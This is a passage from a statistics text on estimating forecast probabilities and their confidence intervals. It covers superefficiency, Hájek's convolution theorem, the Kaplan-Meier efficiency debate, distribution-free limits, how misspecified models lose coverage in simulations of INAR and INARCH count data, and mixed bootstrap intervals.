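With 10,000 draws, the cut-off is 0.1, which is ten standard errors. If μ is 0, the average almost always falls inside the cut-off, so the estimate is exactly right. If μ is 1, the estimate is the same as the sample average. So for any fixed μ, Hodges' estimator is as good as maximum likelihood in large samples, and better at μ = 0, a property statisticians call superefficiency.

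However, the estimate can be much less accurate than the sample average when μ is near zero. If μ is 0.1, the estimate is 0 in about half of all samples, and its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) is about 50 times that of the sample average. With more data, the values of μ where this happens move closer to zero, and the error there grows relative to that of the sample average.

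Regular estimators do not behave like this. Let g(θ) be the quantity of interest, here the forecast probability, and let Tₙ be an estimator of it. Tₙ is regular if, when the true parameter is θ + h/√n, the distribution of

√n (Tₙ − g(θ + h/√n))

converges to the same limit for every h. A shift of h/√n is about the size of the sampling error, so the data cannot reliably reveal it. Regularity requires the estimate to follow such a shift without any change in the distribution of its error. Hodges' estimator fails at μ = 0, because it stays at zero when the mean moves slightly, so its error depends on h. *Toward an Asymptotic Efficiency Theory on Regular Parameter Manifolds* (2025) explains that applied researchers value regular estimators because they make it easy to build confidence intervals that are valid uniformly across parameter values.

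Jaroslav Hájek proved in 1970 that the limiting error of any regular estimator has the same distribution as a sum of two independent quantities, Z + W, where Z is normal with mean zero and variance ∇gᵀ J⁻¹ ∇g, the delta-method variance from the previous section. The result is called the convolution theorem because the distribution of a sum of independent quantities is called a convolution. W can only add variance, so no regular estimator has a smaller limiting variance than the plug-in estimate, for which W is zero.

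The counting estimate is regular, so its variance is the sum of an unavoidable part and the variance of W. For an event with a probability of 1% under a normal model, the variance of the share, multiplied by n, is 0.0099. The unavoidable part is 0.0026, and the variance of W is the other 0.0073. Counting is thus equivalent to taking the best available estimate and adding independent noise with almost three times that estimate's variance.

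*A Second-Order Extension of Hájek's Convolution Theorem with Statistical Applications* (2026) states the theorem for models with "local asymptotic normality". In these models, the log-likelihood near the true parameter behaves in large samples like that of a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The observations need not be independent, so the theorem also applies to suitable time-series models. *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) notes that the best regular estimators outperform other regular ones under a large family of loss functions, not just squared error.

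The restriction to regular estimators excludes some useful methods. *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015) mentions shrinkage estimators, which pull estimates towards a chosen value. It reports that superefficiency can occur only on a set of parameter values with measure zero, such as isolated points. A forecaster with good reason to expect a particular value may still gain from shrinking towards it in a short record. But if the model is right, no estimator can improve on maximum likelihood in the limit across a whole range of parameter values.

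### The Kaplan-Meier debate

Statisticians have argued over this loss of efficiency for decades in survival analysis, where the event is that a patient survives beyond time t. The data are often censored, because some patients leave the study or are still alive when it ends. The Kaplan-Meier estimator adapts counting to censored data. For each time of death up to t, it calculates the share of patients still under observation who survive that moment, then multiplies these shares. Without censoring, the product equals the observed share of patients who survived beyond t.

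In "What price Kaplan-Meier?" (1983), Rupert Miller compared the Kaplan-Meier estimator with maximum likelihood in a correct parametric model. According to *What price semiparametric Cox regression?* (Jullum and Hjort, 2019), Miller found that Kaplan-Meier could be considerably less efficient, especially at very early and very late times.

The exponential model, in which the risk of death per day is constant, shows the pattern. Let u be t divided by the average survival time, so the probability of surviving beyond t is e^(−u). Without censoring, n times the variance of the plug-in estimate is u²e^(−2u), and n times the variance of the observed share is e^(−u)(1 − e^(−u)). The relative efficiency of counting is therefore

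u² / (e^u − 1).

The Kaplan-Meier estimator's efficiency relative to the parametric model peaks at about 65%, when 20% of patients are still alive. For an average survival time of one year, *Asymptotic Relative Efficiency of Parametric and Nonparametric Survival Estimators* (Nemes, 2023) gives relative efficiencies of 12.8% at day 50, 38.2% at day 180 and 58.2% at day 365. At day 50, the Kaplan-Meier estimator therefore needs almost eight times as many patients as the model to be equally precise. The loss is slightly smaller in small samples. With 25 patients, the relative efficiency at day 50 is 16.4%.

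Van der Laan and McKeague point out in *Efficient estimation from right-censored data when failure indicators are missing at random* that Kaplan-Meier is already asymptotically efficient when the shape of the survival curve is unrestricted. A better model-free estimator would therefore not close the gap in precision. The parametric estimate is more precise because it also assumes a shape for the curve.

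Miller's calculation is correct, but it assumes that the model is right. Meier, Karrison, Chappell and Xie replied in 2004 with "The price of Kaplan-Meier". In Jullum and Hjort's summary, they objected that the loss may be less convincing for other quantities or when the model is wrong. Nemes, Gustavsson and Jauhiainen (2022), in *Focused Information Criterion for Restricted Mean Survival Times*, also cite the reply as saying that the correct parametric form is hard to identify.

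Rudolph, Cole and Edwards (2018), in *Parametric assumptions equate to hidden observations*, show both sides of the argument with data on 1,164 HIV-positive women. They estimated the two-year risk of AIDS or death with a model-free estimator and three parametric models. They then added artificial observations, spread evenly over the real ones, until the model-free interval was as short as each model's.

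| Method | Parameters | Two-year risk | 95% interval | Extra observations needed by the model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | – | 0.218 | 0.194 to 0.242 | – |
| Generalized gamma | 3 | 0.210 | 0.189 to 0.231 | 354 |
| Weibull | 2 | 0.200 | 0.180 to 0.219 | 593 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.152 | 0.141 to 0.163 | 3,960 |

Rudolph and colleagues call the last column the "hidden observations" that each model's assumptions add to the sample. The exponential model adds by far the most, but its interval lies entirely below the model-free one. It underestimated the risk at two years and overestimated it later, so its assumption of constant risk did not fit these patients. The generalized gamma model fitted well, so its 354 hidden observations look like a real gain.

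The gain also depends on which quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Nemes and colleagues compared the average survival of women and men with melanoma within a fixed period after diagnosis. Parametric models narrowed the confidence interval for the difference by 27.5% when the period was three years and by 18% when it was five, but by less than 1% when it was ten.

A wrong model can still be more accurate than counting in a short record. Let b be the bias of the plug-in estimate in a long record, and let v_m and v_c be the variances of the plug-in and counting estimates multiplied by n. Jullum and Hjort approximate the mean squared errors as b² + v_m/n for the model and v_c/n for the model-free alternative. The model is therefore more accurate as long as

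n < (v_c − v_m)/b².

For example, suppose the data come from a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the forecaster fits a normal model. The event is a draw more than 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. Its true probability is 0.52%, but the plug-in estimate from the normal model approaches 0.1% as the sample grows. The plug-in estimate still has a smaller mean squared error than counting up to about 280 draws, because counting is imprecise for rare events. Beyond that, counting has the smaller error, and its advantage keeps growing with more draws.

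Jullum and Hjort found a similar result when the model was less wrong. They compared a slightly wrong exponential model with Cox regression, a standard method that assumes no particular shape for the baseline survival curve. With 100 patients, the exponential model was more accurate at every time point. This is a good reason to use a simple model for a point estimate when data are scarce. It doesn't justify using the model's confidence interval, because the interval is still centred on the wrong value.

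### When no past occasion repeats exactly

The counting described so far requires the present situation to have occurred before. Rig counts and air-quality levels repeat, but a measurement such as humidity, recorded precisely enough, never takes exactly the same value twice. The forecaster then has to count outcomes that followed similar values, and choosing how similar they must be reintroduces bias.

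Suppose humidity x is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the probability of rain the next day is x². Today's humidity is 0.5, so the true probability is 0.25. The forecaster has records of 1,000 past days and counts those with humidity within w of today's. The average probability over that window is 0.25 + w²/3.

| Distance w | Matching days | Bias | Standard error | Length of 95% interval | Coverage |
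|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.12 | about 95% |
| 0.3 | 600 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.07 | about 63% |

The wider window gives a shorter interval, but that interval misses the true probability in more than a third of samples. The model is again misspecified, because the forecaster has in effect assumed that the probability is constant within the window. To choose a safe window, the forecaster needs to know how quickly the probability changes with humidity, which is part of what they are trying to learn from the data.

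If the probability changes smoothly, the window can shrink as the record grows, and the estimate is consistent but converges more slowly than a parametric estimate. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, reports that for a smooth relationship with d conditioning variables, the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks like n^(−2/(4+d)). In a correct parametric model with a fixed number of parameters, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data with the parametric model, about six times as much when matching on one variable, and about 23 times when matching on five.

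Barber then considers intervals for the true probability without assuming any smoothness. The data are independent pairs of a feature (such as humidity) and an outcome that is either 0 or 1. Whatever the distribution of the data, the interval must contain the true probability at a new feature value at least 95% of the time, on average over new values. This is easier than requiring 95% at each value. Even so, if each exact feature value has probability zero, the interval's length cannot shrink to zero as the record grows, unless the true probabilities are all 0 or 1.

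Comparing two processes shows why. In process A, the probability of rain is 0.5 at every humidity. In process B, each exact humidity is either always or never followed by rain, depending on a separate fair coin toss made in advance. If no humidity occurs twice, records from A and B look exactly alike, with rain on a random half of the days.

In process B, the true probability for tomorrow is either 0 or 1, and a valid interval must contain the right one 95% of the time. The record doesn't show how the coin fell for today's humidity, so the interval must contain both 0 and 1 at least 90% of the time. The records look alike in process A, so the procedure must give the same intervals there. Barber's first theorem generalizes this argument. When feature values do not repeat, an interval that is valid for the probability under every distribution must also contain the outcome itself at least 95%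 of the time. Such an interval is almost useless for an event as uncertain as a coin toss.

The second theorem turns this into a minimum average length. If the probability is the same at every feature value, the bounds for 95% intervals are:

| True probability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum average length | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The formula does not include the sample size, so the bound is the same for a million days as for a hundred. The value of 0.95 is the average length for a procedure that ignores the data and reports the whole range from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases and an empty set in the rest. For rare events the bound is smaller, but an average length of 0.10 is still ten times the probability of 0.01. Barber also constructed a procedure whose average length approaches the bound whenever the probabilities can be estimated consistently,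 so no other method could have a much shorter average length in those cases.

*Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) later examined the range between repeating and non-repeating values by considering features with M distinct values. The length of a distribution-free interval can go to zero if M is much smaller than n², but it again has a lower bound that does not shrink if M is much larger than n².

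The threshold is surprisingly high, since M can be far larger than n, and most values then never occur in the record. It is this high because a few pairs of days with the same humidity are enough to tell processes A and B apart. With 1,000 days and 10,000 equally likely humidity values, about 50 pairs share a value. The two days in such a pair always have the same outcome in process B, but differ about half the time in process A.

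These results mean that a forecaster who conditions on a continuous measurement cannot get a short, valid interval from the data alone. Dependence between days does not remove this limit, because a guarantee for every possible process must also cover independent days. The results do not affect counting for a series with only a few values, such as the rig counts, where each value recurs often.

One solution is to assume a limit on how quickly the probability can change and widen the interval by the largest bias that this limit allows. Another is to estimate the average probability over a range of humidities instead. The share of rainy days after a humidity between 0.2 and 0.8 is a valid estimate of the average probability over that range, which is 0.28 in the example, and its interval has the right coverage for that average without any smoothness assumption. Barber similarly suggests an interval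 that covers a smoothed version of the true probability. Whether such an average is good enough depends on how much it differs from the probability for a day like today, and a user who needs that day's probability still has to assume some smoothness.

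## What a wrong model does to coverage and interval length

If the model is wrong, the plug-in interval is centred in the wrong place. How often it misses the true probability depends on the size of the bias relative to the standard error.

### Coverage as a function of bias

Suppose the estimate p̂ of a forecast probability p is approximately normal with mean p + B and standard error s, where B is the bias. The forecaster reports p̂ ± c·s, with c = 1.96 for a 95% interval. This interval contains p if p̂ lies within c·s of p. Let b = B/s be the bias in standard errors, and let Z = (p̂ − p − B)/s, which has a standard normal distribution. Then p̂ − p = s(Z + b), so the interval contains p if

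−c − b ≤ Z ≤ c − b,

which has probability

Φ(c − b) − Φ(−c − b).

The course notes *Bias and Coverage* derive the formula this way. Coverage does not depend on the sign of the bias, and a small bias lowers it only slightly. For a 95% interval and small b, coverage is about 0.95 − 0.115b², so a bias of a quarter of a standard error lowers it by less than one percentage point.

A wrong model's bias stays about the same as the record gets longer, so b grows like √n. Let n₀ be the record length at which the bias equals one standard error.

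| Length of record | n₀/4 | n₀ | 4n₀ | 9n₀ | 16n₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in standard errors | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Interval length, relative to n₀ | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Coverage of a 95% interval | 92% | 83% | 48% | 15% | 2% |

Increasing the sample from n₀ to 4n₀ observations halves the interval's length but reduces its coverage from five in six to about one half.

The same arithmetic applies when the bias comes from the sample instead of the model. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compares three surveys with official vaccination figures. The smallest survey had the widest 95% intervals, which contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The largest survey, run through Facebook, had tiny intervals with essentially no chance of containing it. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives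 the √n growth for a poll on the 2024 US presidential election and finds that the poll's errors in predicting Donald Trump's vote share were larger in states with bigger samples.

### A normal model for exponential data

The formula assumes that the reported standard error is correct. A wrong model often gets that wrong too, as a simple example shows.

Suppose the data are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, a common model for waiting times, and the event is that the next draw exceeds 3. The true probability is e^(−3), or 0.0498. If a forecaster fits a normal distribution, the estimated mean and standard deviation both approach 1 as the record grows. The plug-in estimate then converges to 1 − Φ(2), or 0.0228, which is less than half the true value and gives a bias of −0.0270.

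If the normal model were right, the delta method would give the estimate a variance of

φ(2)²(1 + 2²/2)/n = 0.0087/n.

Exponential data have a long right tail, which changes two things. The sample standard deviation has a variance of 2/n instead of 1/(2n), because a few large draws can shift it a lot. Those draws also raise the sample mean, so the two estimates have a covariance of 1/n instead of zero. The actual variance, which the sandwich formula estimates, is

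φ(2)²(1 + 2² × 2 + 2 × 2 × 1)/n = 0.0379/n.

The usual standard error is therefore less than half the actual one. If the forecaster reports a standard error r when the actual one is s, the coverage becomes Φ((c·r − B)/s) − Φ((−c·r − B)/s). The table gives the results for nominal 95% intervals, with the counting interval for comparison.

| | Length, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 100 | Length, n = 400 | Coverage, n = 400 |
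|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, usual standard error | 0.037 | 32% | 0.018 | 3% |
| Normal model, sandwich standard error | 0.076 | 72% | 0.038 | 21% |
| Counting | 0.085 | 95% | 0.043 | 95% |

These are first-order approximations, which treat the estimates as normal and the lengths as fixed. In practice the usual interval gets longer when the estimate is high, so its coverage at n = 400 is nearer 10% than 3%. The counting interval's coverage is also too low in the smaller sample, where only five of the 100 draws exceed 3 on average. An exact binomial calculation gives 88%, compared with about 97% for Wilson's interval. By n = 400 the counting interval's exact coverage is 95%.

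The sandwich correction more than doubles the coverage at n = 100, but the corrected interval is only about 10% shorter than the counting interval. Most of the model's apparent advantage in precision in the first row of the table came from a standard error that was too small.

The result also depends on the event. The exponential and the best-fitting normal distribution both give a probability of about 0.105 for a draw above 2.25. The estimate for that event therefore has almost no bias, and only the width of the usual interval is wrong. That interval covers the true probability about 69% of the time, while the sandwich interval covers it about 95% of the time.

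### A simulation with three kinds of count data

Faymonville and colleagues tested these intervals on time series of counts. They simulated 500 series at each of four lengths from three processes:

- an INAR(1) process with α = 0.5 and Poisson arrivals with mean 1;
- an INAR(1) process with α = 0.5 and negative binomial arrivals, which also have mean 1 but a variance of 1.5;
- an INARCH(1) process with β = 1 and α = 0.5.

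All three series have a long-run mean of 2. The event was a next count of 1 or 2. For each series, they used large-sample formulas to compute three nominal 95% intervals: one from a Poisson INAR(1) model, one from an INARCH(1) model and one from counting. The model-based intervals used the usual standard errors. The table gives coverage, with mean length in brackets.

| Data | Method | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 |
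|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson INAR | Poisson INAR (right) | 93.4% (0.133) | 94.2% (0.059) | 95.2% (0.044) | 95.8% (0.019) |
| | INARCH (wrong) | 44.0% (0.101) | 35.2% (0.043) | 35.4% (0.034) | 12.2% (0.014) |
| | Counting | 91.5% (0.423) | 94.4% (0.199) | 93.4% (0.151) | 96.4% (0.065) |
| Negative binomial INAR | Poisson INAR (wrong) | 71.6% (0.123) | 55.0% (0.054) | 48.4% (0.039) | 29.4% (0.017) |
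| | INARCH (wrong) | 54.8% (0.105) | 19.0% (0.045) | 14.0% (0.033) | 8.6% (0.014) |
| | Counting | 89.0% (0.441) | 94.4% (0.221) | 92.6% (0.152) | 94.4% (0.070) |
| INARCH | Poisson INAR (wrong) | 73.2% (0.115) | 30.2% (0.050) | 17.4% (0.036) | 8.4% (0.017) |
| | INARCH (right) | 93.2% (0.101) | 91.8% (0.042) | 91.8% (0.031) | 94.4% (0.014) |
| | Counting | 91.3% (0.452) | 95.0% (0.211) | 92.6% (0.155) | 96.8% (0.070) |

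These coverages are themselves estimates, which *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) says few researchers seem to appreciate. A coverage C estimated from 500 samples has a standard error of √(C(1 − C)/500), which is about 1.0 percentage point near 95%, 2.2 points near 50% and 1.5 points near 12%. The difference between 35.2% and 35.4% could therefore easily be due to chance, but the fall from 44.0% to 12.2% is far too large for that.

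Some smaller shortfalls are also too large to be due to chance. Intervals from counting cover the true value only 89.0% to 91.5% of the time with 100 observations, when some counts have very few past matches. Intervals from the correct INARCH model cover it 91.8% of the time at n = 500 and n = 1,000, more than three standard errors below 95%. Coverage from large-sample formulas can be a few points too low even when their assumptions hold, but this shortfall disappears in longer records, while the shortfall from a wrong model grows.

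Interval length does not show which model is right. INARCH intervals are the shortest for every process and every record length, even though only one of the three processes is INARCH. On the Poisson INAR data, a forecaster who chose the model with the shorter interval would always choose the wrong one. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, also found that a wrong model can give a shorter interval, in this case a regression that replaces estimated class probabilities with the most likely class. In the main simulation, its interval was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value 1% of the time.

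*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reviewed a journal volume and found that 53% of its simulation studies reported coverage, but only 14% reported interval length. A study that reports only one of the two cannot show the trade-off between them, because making an interval longer can always increase its coverage.

### Where the bias comes from

We can estimate the size of the bias from the table. At n = 100, the intervals from the wrong INARCH model on Poisson INAR data have a mean length of 0.101, so the standard error is about 0.101/3.92 = 0.026. By the coverage formula, their 44% coverage corresponds to a bias of 2.1 standard errors, or about 0.054. But the same calculation at n = 5,000 gives a bias of only 0.011, although the bias of a fixed wrong model should hardly change between the two sample sizes.

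The calculation goes wrong because it assumes a single bias, but the bias depends on the last count, which differs across the simulated series. We can work out the bias exactly here because the INARCH model has the right equation for the mean, 1 + 0.5x after a count of x. Its Poisson likelihood estimates a correct mean equation consistently even when the counts are not Poisson, so the fitted parameters converge to β = 1 and α = 0.5. The next table compares the resulting probabilities with the true ones. The standard errors come from the usual formula for the INARCH model, and the last row comes from the coverage formula.

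| Last count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples | 13.5% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| True probability of 1 or 2 next | 0.552 | 0.644 | 0.598 | 0.483 | 0.356 | 0.247 |
| Limit of the INARCH estimate | 0.552 | 0.586 | 0.541 | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.291 |
| Bias | 0 | −0.058 | −0.056 | −0.021 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| Standard error, n = 100 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.059 |
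| Approximate coverage, n = 100 | 95% | 0% | 16% | 91% | 94% | 89% |

Averaging these figures over the last counts gives a mean interval length of 0.099 and coverage of about 47%. The simulation gave 0.101 and 44.0%, differences within sampling error.

Most of the failure comes from series that end on 1 or 2. After a 1, the INARCH model predicts a mean of 1.5, close to √2, where the delta method gives a standard error of zero. The reported standard error is therefore tiny where the bias is largest. No choice of parameters could make the model correct here, because an INARCH model can never give this event a probability above 0.587, and the true probability is 0.644 after a 1 and 0.598 after a 2.

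A sandwich correction would make the intervals even shorter and cause them to miss more often, because Poisson INAR counts vary less around their mean than the INARCH model assumes.

After a zero, the two models agree and there is no bias. About 13.5% of series end on a zero, and for those the interval keeps its 95% coverage however long the record is. Overall coverage therefore levels off at about 13%, close to the 12.2% in the simulation at n = 5,000. This average hides how much coverage depends on the last value, since the interval practically never contains the truth when a series ends on a 1.

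The forecast after a zero is reliable only for this particular error, so a forecaster would need to know how the model is wrong to know which forecasts to trust. With negative binomial arrivals, the true probability of a 1 or 2 after a zero is 0.444, but the INARCH estimate still converges to 0.552.

### A better estimate with a worse interval

The wrong model has had poor coverage so far, but in a short record it can still have a lower mean squared error than counting.

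For the INARCH model on Poisson INAR data, the squared bias averages about 0.0020 over the last counts. A rough typical error for each method is the square root of the sum of this average and the squared standard error implied by the method's mean interval length.

| | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, wrong INARCH model (percentage points) | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
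| Typical error, counting (percentage points) | 10.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Coverage, wrong INARCH model | 44.0% | 35.2% | 35.4% | 12.2% |
| Coverage, counting | 91.5% | 94.4% | 93.4% | 96.4% |

With 100 observations, the wrong model's estimate is about twice as accurate as counting, but its interval contains the truth less than half the time. The two estimates become about equally accurate somewhere between 500 and 1,000 observations. After that, counting is better in both accuracy and coverage.

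The more precise a model is compared with counting, the lower its coverage can fall while its estimate is still the more accurate one. Suppose the counting interval is k times as long as the model's interval, and both reported standard errors are correct. The two estimates have the same mean squared error when B² + s² = k²s², where B is the model's bias and s is its standard error, so the bias is then √(k² − 1) standard errors. At that point, the model's 95% interval covers 59% of the time if k is 2, 19% if k is 3, and 3% if k is 4.

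Wrong models do not always have this advantage. In the exponential example, the normal model's estimate is biased and varies almost as much as the counting estimate. By the same first-order approximation, it is more accurate than counting only up to about 13 observations. At n = 100, its typical error is 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for counting.

*Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (Hjort, 2026), a paper from the early 1990s posted in 2026, works out how wrong a simple model can be before adding one parameter makes it more accurate. For example, the Weibull distribution adds a shape parameter γ to the exponential distribution, which is the case γ = 1. In large samples, the exponential model gives the smaller mean squared error as long as γ is within 0.779/√n of 1, or between about 0.92 and 1.08 with 100 observations. A normal model is more accurate than a Student t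 model if the true distribution is a t distribution with at least 1.458√n degrees of freedom, or about 15 with 100 observations. These limits are the same for every quantity a forecaster might estimate, including every event probability.

The effect on intervals does depend on the quantity being estimated. When the shape parameter is exactly at the upper limit, where the exponential and Weibull models are equally accurate, Hjort's formulas imply that the exponential model's 95% interval covers the true value about 92% of the time for the probability of exceeding three times the average, and about 78% of the time for the probability of exceeding seven times the average. Hjort shows that any such error in the model lowers coverage unless the estimate remains unbiased. But the loss is often small. A 90% interval still covers the true value at least 85% of the time if the bias is below 0.54 standard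 errors.

Hector (2026), in *How useful is a wrong model?*, goes further and argues that a model can be useful without being right. For a linear regression used to estimate the mean of each observation, Hector measures the model's usefulness by the variance of the observations divided by the model's average squared bias. This ratio is never zero, so an estimate that gives the model the right amount of weight always has a smaller total squared error than one that ignores the model. But the total can be smaller even when the estimate has large errors on the few observations that the model fits badly.

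Whether accuracy or coverage matters more depends on how the forecast is used. A supplier who bases each of hundreds of similar production decisions on an estimated probability will usually lose least by using the estimator with the smallest mean squared error. But a supplier who needs an upper limit on the probability of running out of parts relies on the interval, and a limit that is too low more than half the time is dangerous.

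Coverage is also a crude measure, because it treats a near miss like a large one. *Prediction of Rare Channel Conditions using Bayesian Statistics and Extreme Value Theory* (2024) notes that an interval with a very small bias can be accurate even if it doesn't meet its guarantee. With a million observations, an interval may miss the true probability by a tenth of a percentage point every time, but that would change few decisions. Hjort considers a measure that penalizes both misses and length, and finds that a slightly wrong simple model can do better on it than a correct larger one. These are good reasons to tolerate some loss of coverage when the bias is known to be small. But the simulated INARCH model was wrong by almost six percentage points after the two most common counts, and its intervals gave no sign of the error.

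A forecaster can also keep the more accurate estimate and give it a longer interval. Kaplan and Liu (2025), in *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators*, consider a biased estimate whose mean squared error is no larger than that of an unbiased one. An interval built from the biased estimate's own standard error always contains the truth too rarely. If the biased estimate has no variance, for example, the interval has zero length and never contains the truth. Kaplan and Liu show that a 95% interval around the biased estimate has at least 95% coverage if it uses the unbiased estimate's standard error instead. A forecaster would therefore report the plug-in estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors of the counting estimate. This interval is as long as the counting interval, but its centre is typically closer to the truth.

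The guarantee requires the biased estimate to be at least as accurate as the unbiased one. A forecaster who doesn't know how good the model is cannot assume this. For the INARCH model after a count of 1, the condition holds up to about 250 observations. By 2,000 observations, even the longer interval almost always misses the true value. In the exponential example, the condition already fails at n = 100, where coverage is about 79%.

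## Bootstrap intervals when the model is in doubt

The simulated intervals in the previous section came from large-sample formulas, which need a variance that is hard to calculate when the model may be wrong. With the bootstrap, the forecaster instead generates many artificial records, repeats the estimation on each, and uses the spread of the results to judge how far off the original estimate might be.

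### The four steps

Faymonville and colleagues build a 95% interval for a forecast probability p as follows:

1. Estimate the probability from the record. Call the result p̂.
2. Generate an artificial series of the same length and apply the same estimator to it, which gives p̂*.
3. Repeat step 2 many times (500 in their simulations) and note each difference p̂* − p̂.
4. Find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the differences, q₁ and q₂, and report the interval from p̂ − q₂ to p̂ − q₁.

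The differences in step 3 stand in for the unknown error p̂ − p. Suppose 95% of the artificial estimates fall between 0.03 below p̂ and 0.05 above it. If the real estimate errs in the same way, the true probability lies between 0.05 below p̂ and 0.03 above it. This is why step 4 swaps the quantiles. p̂* is always the estimated probability after the real record's latest count, even when the artificial series ends on a different count.

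### How to estimate and how to generate

In these steps, the forecaster can estimate the probability with a model or by counting, and can generate the artificial series from the fitted model or from counted transitions. A fitted INAR(1) model generates the next count by thinning the last one and adding random arrivals. With counted transitions, the count after a 2, for example, is a random draw from all the counts that followed a 2 in the real record.

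| | Series from the fitted model | Series from counted transitions |
|---|---|---|
| **Plug-in estimate** | Fully parametric bootstrap | Mixed bootstrap |
| **Counting estimate** | Right centre, but the width relies on the model | Fully non-parametric bootstrap |

Faymonville and colleagues recommend the mixed bootstrap for forecasters who want to use a model but doubt it. In the earlier example of rigs that start in pairs, a fitted Poisson model generates weekly starts with only half the real variance, so the fully parametric bootstrap gives roughly the usual interval. Resampling the real weeks instead gives roughly the wider sandwich interval.

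Hjort (1991), in *On inference in parametric survival data models*, showed for independent data that, in large samples, resampling the data reproduces the estimator's real variability whether or not the model is right, while the parametric bootstrap does so only if the model is right. *Assessing Estimation Uncertainty under Model Misspecification* (2023) proves a similar result for a bootstrap of generalized linear models, which include Poisson regression.

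For a time series, the mixed bootstrap relies on the same first-order Markov assumption as the counting estimate. If the next value in the real series depends on more than the current one, the artificial series lack that dependence, and the interval may have the wrong width.

### Coverage of the best-fitting model's probability

Faymonville and colleagues tested both bootstraps on the three simulated processes from the previous section, always fitting a Poisson INAR(1) model. The event was again that the next count is 1 or 2. They measured how often the intervals contained the event's probability under the best-fitting Poisson INAR(1) model, which they approximated by fitting the model to a million observations. The table gives this coverage, with mean interval length in brackets.

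| Data | Bootstrap | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial INAR | Parametric | 87.2% (0.128) | 92.2% (0.057) | 89.0% (0.041) | 91.4% (0.018) |
| | Mixed | 89.2% (0.139) | 94.2% (0.062) | 93.0% (0.044) | 93.2% (0.019) |
| INARCH | Parametric | 89.2% (0.122) | 90.2% (0.053) | 92.2% (0.039) | 92.4% (0.018) |
| | Mixed | 89.8% (0.129) | 91.4% (0.056) | 94.0% (0.041) | 94.4% (0.019) |
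| Poisson INAR (model right) | Parametric | 90.0% (0.130) | 93.0% (0.058) | 94.6% (0.043) | 95.6% (0.019) |
| | Mixed | 90.6% (0.132) | 93.0% (0.058) | 94.0% (0.043) | 95.2% (0.019) |

For negative binomial data at n = 5,000, the mixed bootstrap has 93.2% coverage and the parametric one 91.4%. With 500 series, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. But the mixed bootstrap has higher coverage in all eight comparisons where the model is wrong, which would happen only once in 256 times if the two were equally good. The improvement is real but small, about two percentage points on average, and the mixed bootstrap's intervals are 5 to 9% longer.

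When the model is right, mixed bootstrap intervals are barely longer on average than model-based ones. Their length varies more from sample to sample, however, because resampling gives a less stable estimate of the spread. For exponential data, Hjort calculates that the resampling estimate of the variance is twice as variable as the model-based one.

### Why the bias remains

These coverages look much better than those in the previous section because they are measured against the best-fitting model's probability instead of the true probability, not because of the bootstrap. There, large-sample intervals from a Poisson INAR model contained the true probability in only 29.4% of the negative binomial series at n = 5,000.

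In *Joint semi-parametric INAR bootstrap inference for model coefficients and innovation distribution*, Faymonville and Jentsch (2025) tested the fully parametric bootstrap against true values, using the same negative binomial process. One target was the probability of no new arrivals, 0.444. After a zero count there are no existing units to survive, so this is also the probability that the next count is zero.

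| Length of record | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the true probability | 44.6% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Mean length of interval | 0.223 | 0.101 | 0.071 |

At n = 100, coverage is close to one half, so one end of a typical interval lies near the true value. The bias is therefore about half the interval's length, or 0.11. The mixed bootstrap makes the intervals up to a tenth longer, which would not make up for a bias of this size in the longer records.

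The bias remains because of the subtraction in step 3. When the artificial series come from counted transitions, the forecaster fully knows the process that generates them. The event's true probability under that process is the counting estimate, p̂_c, while the best-fitting model gives the plug-in estimate, p̂ₘ. The forecaster can therefore calculate the model's bias in the artificial setting, which is p̂ₘ − p̂_c. But step 3 subtracts p̂ₘ from each artificial estimate, so the differences centre on zero and do not reflect this bias.

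Subtracting p̂_c instead would correct for the bias, but the interval would then be too short. It would lie around p̂_c with the width of the mixed interval, even though p̂_c is much less precise than p̂ₘ. In the simulation with negative binomial data at n = 5,000, the counting interval is 3.7 times as long as the mixed one, so the corrected interval would contain the truth only about 40% of the time.

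Faymonville and colleagues say clearly that the two probabilities coincide only if the model is right. But they also describe the mixed intervals as "larger but more honest" and conclude that the method can properly take doubts about the model into account. These claims are true of the estimate's variability, but a forecaster who wants the true probability could easily think they apply to that probability too.

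### Who wants the best-fitting probability

Some users do want the best-fitting model's probability. A manager at a supplier whose stock-control software has a built-in Poisson model may ask how much its output would change with a different record. A researcher may fit the same simple model to many regions to summarize how they differ. Hjort argues that estimating the "least false" parameter is meaningful even when the model is wrong, as long as the measure of distance between model and truth is reasonable.

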